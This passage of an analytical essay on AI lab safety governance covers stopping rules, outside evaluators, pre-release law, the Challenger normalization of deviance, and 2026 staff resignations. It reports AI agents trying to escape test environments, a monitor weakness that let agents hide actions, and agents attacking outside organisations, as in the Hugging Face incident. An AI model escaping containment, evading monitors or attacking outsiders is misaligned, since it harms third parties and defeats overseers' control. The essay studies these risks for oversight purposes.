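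The automatic stop is a useful addition to the August rule, which relied on staff to pause the work. It would stop the run if an alert arrived while everyone was asleep. But a tired engineer could acknowledge an alert without resolving it, just to keep the run going, so the system should also stop if nobody resolves the alert by a second deadline.

The vetoes would be a larger improvement, because under the 2025 framework the chief executive can reject the safety group's advice. But the reviewers DoNews lists all work for the company, and at least two of them would normally want its research to succeed. Performance reviews could help if they penalized managers as much for hiding a danger as for missing a deadline. Otherwise, managers would have little reason to delay.

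OpenAI has adopted at least part of its proposal. In its October statement, the company said it uses safety cases to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can proceed, and that these now include extensive attempts by AI agents to break containment. Publishing even a redacted safety case before each restart would let outside experts look for missing steps in time to act on them.

### Outside evaluators

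METR and Redwood Research have come closest to acting as a monitoring committee at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups did a pilot review of the company's internal safeguards earlier that year. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but they hadn't verified this.

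That finding matters for the October restart because OpenAI relied partly on its monitors to detect an escape. The review took place before 1 October, so the monitors may have been fixed by then. But a company that has overlooked weaknesses in its own monitoring has good reason to let someone else check the repairs before it restarts.

A monitoring committee sees a trial's results while the trial is running and compares them with limits set in advance. By contrast, METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack only after the harm had happened, and their investigation covered just a week of events.

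Evaluators who work inside a company could see problems sooner. Anthropic committed to admitting them in September, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The value of these pledges depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see and disclose. An evaluator who can read safety documents but not the records of live runs might miss an escape, and one who can't speak publicly has little influence if the company ignores a warning.

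Giving evaluators a veto would raise some of the same difficulties as giving one to internal reviewers. A more modest arrangement would let evaluators order a short pause, perhaps 48 hours, and require the board's safety committee to give written reasons for resuming against their advice. This would give outsiders some protection when the evaluators' concerns were justified, and a mistaken pause would delay the company by two days.

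### Learning from limited use

One argument against long pauses is that some faults appear only when people use a model. Suppose a fault occurs once in every 10,000 uses. A developer who runs 2,000 realistic tests has an 82% chance of missing it. A limited release with 50,000 uses would almost certainly reveal it, causing about five failures. A wide release that reached 10 million uses before anyone noticed the fault would cause about 1,000.

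This is a strong argument for a limited release over a wide one. It is also a reason not to require laboratory tests to find every fault, because they can't. Drug regulators accept the same limitation and keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug.

But the argument works best when each failure is small and people can repair the damage. Even one failure is unacceptable if it could start a catastrophe. The argument also works better when the people at risk have agreed to take part. A customer can stop using an experimental assistant, but a company whose computers it attacks can't opt out. After a broad review of its models' activity, OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about incidents of unauthorised activity linked to its agents. OpenAI learned from the incidents, while outsiders had to check their systems.

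Developers can learn some of the same lessons without exposing anyone. During the September pause, in a test meant to secure OpenAI's own systems, the company's agents found that a known fault in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, could let attackers run their own code on affected computers. Brotli's developers had corrected the fault in February, before anyone realised it was a security risk, but hadn't released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them, so the test also benefited people outside the company.

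OpenAI's offline world also lets agents practise browsing and using applications without touching real websites. The company says that training and most testing don't need live internet access. Some tests still do, because a stored web page can't respond as a person would. For those tests, the developer should start with people and companies that have agreed to take part, watch every run, and decide beforehand how many failures will end the testing.

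### What the law can stop before release

Most AI laws cover the products developers sell or the documents they publish, so they give governments little power to stop a training run or an internal test. The table compares the main rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Main duties | Power over an experiment before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for powerful general-purpose models in force | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | Weak, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market |
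| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and assess catastrophic risk from internal use | Can expose poor practices and lead to fines, but requires no permission to begin |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Similar to California's |
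| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Set up internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor | None that a court can enforce |

The EU has the most power over a finished model, because the European Commission can order the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. Developers therefore have a reason to manage risks during training, since they may have to defend their choices later. That reason is much weaker for a developer that never intends to sell a model in Europe.

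California's law covers more of what happens inside a company. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But it defines reportable incidents narrowly, and covers loss of control of a model mainly when it causes death or injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which exposed data but injured nobody, might not qualify unless it also showed that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

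OpenAI's document for complying with these two laws reflects the laws' limits. OpenAI applies it to models it has released, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. The company won't deploy a model that still poses too much risk without further safeguards, and it may approve continued development if the risk is acceptable. This suggests that it should not approve continued development of a more dangerous model, but the document explicitly bans only deployment.

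New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill in 2025, which would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even that version exempted any use reasonably necessary to develop or evaluate a model. The exemption makes sense for harmless tests, since developers need to find out whether a model is dangerous before they release it, but it would also have covered many of the experiments most likely to endanger outsiders.

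Illinois will require audits from 2028. An audit can show whether a company follows its own rules, which the public otherwise has to take on trust. But an auditor who visits once a year would probably miss a test that goes wrong over a weekend, and several generations of models may appear before the first audit.

The American pathogen policy described earlier can stop an experiment more directly because the government pays for much of the research. The leading AI developers rely mainly on private money, so a similar rule would need a law requiring a licence for the most dangerous training runs and tests. A regulator could then put a run on hold, as the FDA can with a drug trial. The regulator would need experts who could judge the evidence quickly, since a hold that lasted months after a minor fault would delay useful work. To exempt most research, the law could apply only to models that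 have reached a stated level of danger, or whose developers can't show they are below it.

In an essay of 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). The limits would rely partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2.

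Everyone would know a limit of this kind before seeing the results, which is also the main advantage of a clinical stopping rule. But Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. It could also miss a model that RL had made much better at using hacking tools but not much better at predicting text. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from its internal code. If perplexity is to trigger a legal halt, an independent body would have to measure it, alongside direct tests of what the model can do.

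## How scientific culture changes what counts as acceptable risk

A limit on risk can loosen without anyone deciding to loosen it. If no harm follows several warnings in a row, the people who apply the limit may stop treating them as warnings. The best-studied example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

### How damage came to seem normal

On 28 January 1986, Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Under pressure from NASA, their managers overruled them, and Challenger lifted off at 36°F (2°C).

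Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights too. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how engineers and managers came to accept this. Each time they found damage, they analysed it and concluded that the shuttle could still fly safely. The next flight's return seemed to prove them right. They then compared any new damage with what they had accepted last time, rather than with the original design, which allowed for none. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance.

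The warnings were hard to interpret at the time. After a flight with bad damage, the next might have little or none, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. They thought very unusual damage was unlikely to happen again, and took frequent damage as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. NASA halted flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it did not have the time or money to study thoroughly a problem that the shuttle seemed able to withstand. Senior officials relied on the project teams' own analyses, so NASA's formal reviews repeated the teams' conclusions.

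Vaughan had expected to find misconduct. According to Columbia Magazine, she instead found that NASA had a clear decision process and consistently followed it. This made the problem harder to notice, because people who had obeyed every rule believed they had done everything possible for safety.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle near 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it near 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

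The record of similar rockets supported the engineers. About 4% of earlier solid-fuel rocket flights had failed (121 of nearly 2,900). Feynman thought that great care might get the failure rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the chance was close to 1 or ought to be.

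Feynman also showed how a safety rule can weaken while everyone claims to follow it. NASA originally approved an engine for a certain running time only if two sample engines had each run for twice that long without failing. The US aviation regulator counted a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. But when cracks appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made that the limit for the blades, which left no margin. Officials then argued that only a complete break counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he doubted that anyone knew this with enough certainty.

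Before Challenger's last flight, officials had used similar reasoning about the O-rings. The worst erosion on an earlier flight had gone one-third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test, so they claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge with a beam that cracks one-third of the way through under a normal load. The crack means the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

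Feynman likened relying on past flights to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next. Vaughan rejects the comparison in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, writing that their analysis and the safe flights had convinced people at NASA that flying was safe. She is probably right about what they believed, but the safe flights proved little, as Feynman said.

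Their disagreement affects what to do after an accident. If managers knowingly gambled, replacing them should help. After Challenger, NASA transferred some of the managers responsible, and others retired early. NASA also set up a safety office, but didn't give it the direct authority over safety work that the investigators had asked for. Programmes still funded the local safety teams that checked them. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up after insulating foam hit its wing. Foam had struck shuttles for years, and engineers had come to accept it much as they had accepted O-ring damage. This strongly supports Vaughan's view that changing the people isn't enough.

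### What a run of safe flights can prove

Challenger's managers could point to 24 shuttle launches without a disaster. To work out how much this proved, let p be the chance of disaster on each flight. If the flights are alike and independent, the chance of n safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest risk that is still reasonably consistent with the record. When n is large, the answer is close to

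p ≈ 3/n

which statisticians call the rule of three. For 24 flights it gives 12.5%, and the exact answer is 11.7%. The flights could therefore rule out only risks above roughly 12%.

| Runs without disaster | 95% upper bound on the risk per run | Chance of this record if the true risk is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | about 12% | 79% |
| 100 | about 3% | 37% |
| 300 | about 1% | 5% |
| 300,000 | about 0.001% | practically zero |

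NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights to support the managers' figure in this way. Someone who, before the first flight, thought the managers and engineers equally likely to be right should have been only 56% confident in the managers after 24 safe flights. By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, they had flown 135 missions, and two of them, or about 1 in 68, had ended in disaster.

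Counting only disasters also ignores earlier warning signs. NASA had seen problems with the O-rings several times before anyone died. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before relying on a report that they found none. The same caution applies to AI developers' reports, since Anthropic's first search of its cyber tests missed a serious case.

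### Why past AI runs are a poor guide

The 3/n bound assumes that the next run will be like the previous ones. Challenger's last launch was much colder than any flight the engineers had data on, so even the 12% bound didn't strictly apply.

This assumption doesn't hold in AI development, because developers intend each new model to do things the last one couldn't. For example, the UK AI Security Institute had clean runs with five models, but the more capable Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in 21% of its runs.

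A developer can still learn from old runs about problems that don't depend on a model's ability, such as how often staff set up a network incorrectly. But the same mistake may have worse consequences with a stronger model.

AI developers could also repeat NASA's habit of comparing each fault with the last one they accepted. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from an isolated test environment in 1.5% of test runs. Publishing the figure helps outsiders judge the next model. But if a developer accepted any new model whose rate was no more than 30% higher than the previous one's, the rate could rise from 1.5% to 5.6% after five more models, although no single step looked large. A fixed limit would prevent this if the developer also kept the same definition of an escape attempt.

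### Curiosity, credit, money and mission

Scientists also have personal reasons to accept more risk. At a government hearing in 1954, Robert Oppenheimer explained why opposition to the hydrogen bomb had faded after physicists found a better design. He said that when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue about its use only after it works, as had happened with the atomic bomb. Rotblat's colleagues on the Manhattan Project also most often gave curiosity as their reason for staying. These are first-hand accounts, but we can't tell from them how many scientists would have stopped if the work had interested them less.

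The wish to be first has been better studied. In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied biologists who work out the structures of proteins. Projects with more scientific potential attracted more competition, and the biologists finished them faster but produced lower-quality structures. This supports the claim that competition makes people hurry, but because the projects endangered nobody, the study did not directly test whether competition makes people accept more danger to others.

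The evidence about prizes is mostly anecdotal. James Watson's memoir *The Double Helix* describes a race to find the structure of DNA with a Nobel Prize in mind, but scientists would probably have wanted to solve that problem without the prize.

A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were about 27% more likely than others to report favourable results. Companies may sponsor treatments that already look promising, so bias may not explain the whole difference. The finding is still a good reason to have an AI company's safety claims checked by someone who owns no shares in it.

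Loyalty to a mission can be just as powerful, because it makes going ahead a duty. Vaughan describes a "can-do" attitude at NASA, where staff took pride in meeting difficult schedules. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described a similar motive. In a post quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he wrote that people at the company believed nobody else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". This is one former employee's impression, but it fits Anthropic's public argument that careful developers should stay at the front of the field.

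### Scientists who held back

Culture can also make limits stricter. In the early 1970s, the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which could cause tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. After other scientists objected, he postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and several colleagues publicly called for a pause in such research, which led to the Asilomar conference.

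About 140 people, mostly biologists, attended. They matched the precautions to the danger of each kind of experiment. Riskier work needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments had to wait. NIH issued detailed rules in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety grew. These rules loosened through public decisions that people could dispute, unlike NASA's limits.

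Asilomar had weaknesses. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and scientists who wanted to do the research set most of the terms. A pause is also easier to agree to when it will probably be short.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror-image bacteria, and that the viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala, had worked towards making a mirror cell herself. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders not support attempts to do so, unless compelling evidence showed that this would be safe.

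Several things made restraint easier here than in AI:

| | Asilomar, 1975 | Mirror organisms, 2024 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of the work | Early experiments | Probably at least a decade away | Products in wide use |
| Safer route to the benefits | Weakened bacteria and sealed laboratories | Mirror molecules made without living cells | Existing models, which offer only some of the hoped-for benefits |
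| What stopping would cost | A short delay | A distant research goal | Revenue and a lead over rivals |

In both biological cases, respected scientists with something to lose raised concerns early, and the public funders of most of the research could back them up. Mirror-life researchers could also describe a specific danger and keep most of the medical benefits by making mirror molecules chemically. AI researchers disagree more about what the danger is, and their employers already earn money from the technology.

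People can still show restraint when the potential benefits are large. Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts studied geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The possible benefits ran to hundreds of billions of dollars or more, yet people avoided these technologies or pursued them slowly. AI Impacts attributes much of this to social norms backed by enforceable rules. It also found that scientists have the most influence early in a technology's development, and that regulators get more blame for approving something harmful than for refusing something useful.

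The comparison with AI is weakest on who profits. An AI developer can sell a better model straight away, whereas a company that built nuclear plants wouldn't have collected most of the value of cleaner air, and a vaccine maker couldn't have captured the value of every life saved by finishing a month sooner. The restraint wasn't always wise, either. AI Impacts thinks that public support for the strict American nuclear safety rules is a serious mistake, and that challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Norms can also change quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it rose more than 20-fold in two years.

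### From GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

AI developers once showed similar restraint over models that now look harmless. When OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then widened access in steps while watching for misuse, an approach called staged release. It published larger versions in May and August, then the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

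That was a reasonable basis for releasing GPT-2, but it gave little indication of what would happen with more capable models. In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own computers, so that it could cut off customers who misused it, and kept a waiting list until late 2021. A year later it opened ChatGPT to the public. In 2023, Meta let almost anyone download Llama 2, and nobody could take back the copies afterwards. By August 2025, OpenAI was also publishing downloadable models far more capable than GPT-2.

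Some of this loosening came from evidence. OpenAI had feared that GPT-2 would cause a flood of disinformation, but that flood didn't appear. Before publishing its 2025 models, the company trained them on dangerous tasks to see how harmful they could become. Commercial competition also grew over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from evidence.

Developers have also become stricter about particular dangers. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group in September 2026 because of its hacking ability. But staged release comes too late to prevent break-ins during training and testing.

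David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned around the start of October 2026 and then argued in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's policy of "iterative deployment" amounts to trial and error. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. As an invented example, if each new model fails half as often as the last but each failure does five times as much harm, the expected harm still rises 2.5-fold with each model.

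Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* notes that those industries also learned many of their lessons from accidents. Robinson's argument is therefore strongest for failures that nobody could repair.

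### Employees who objected in 2026

AI safety staff have objected publicly since at least 2024, when Jan Leike left OpenAI saying that it had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote in a resignation letter that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving, so his letter is weak evidence about any particular risk. In July 2026, more than 1,000 AI company employees signed the open letter calling for a slowdown.

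Coxon's resignation on 8 September attracted far more attention. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both of "gambling with our lives". According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. Giving up the shares suggests he was sincere, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but worried about what competitive pressure would do later. His evidence therefore supports a warning about the company's incentives better than an accusation of misconduct.

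Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. IBTimes Australia quotes Hubinger as saying that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is more than 10%, and that the company didn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence. (Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* gives the figure as *under* 10%, probably because someone misread the "greater than" sign in his post.) When CNN asked Anthropic to respond, the company pointed to a later post in which Hubinger said that present models pose little risk of this kind. That reply didn't address Coxon's warning, which was about future models. He had already said that current ones couldn't cause extinction.

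It is unusual for a senior employee to say this in public and keep working on the technology. This may be because Anthropic tolerates dissent, which is healthy, or because its staff have grown used to a risk that would shock people in most other industries, or both. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic works hard at its safety culture and does better than its rivals, but has met staff who think they will muddle through because they are better at running things than other companies.

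Robinson complained that warnings had stopped affecting decisions at OpenAI. In an interview described in Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026), he said the company kept training and deploying models while publishing warnings about them. He thought it moved too fast for him to change this from inside. An OpenAI spokesperson had already replied to his essay that the company keeps strengthening its safety practices, doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely handle, and pauses training or holds models back when necessary. The pauses of 2026 support part of this reply, but the July attack on Hugging Face is evidence against the claim that OpenAI could safely handle its models.

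The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang is harder to judge. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni and Korbak were told they had been fired over their contact with outside safety groups. Balesni denied sharing company secrets. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to it for her work and couldn't get the IT department to disconnect it. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, the company said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in their letter and doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns.

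Outsiders can't check either account without the records. Companies need to protect secrets, especially ones that would help someone steal or misuse a dangerous model. But the remaining staff can't tell which conversations weren't allowed. OpenAI could help them by publishing clear rules about what safety staff may tell outside evaluators, and by letting an independent person review such dismissals.

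A company's limits on risk can also loosen because people leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers think an experiment is too dangerous, and 10 of those 30 resign. The share who object falls from 30% to 22%, so in a survey the staff would seem to have become more comfortable with the risk. A company could detect this by asking the same questions every year and counting the earlier answers of people who had left since the last survey.
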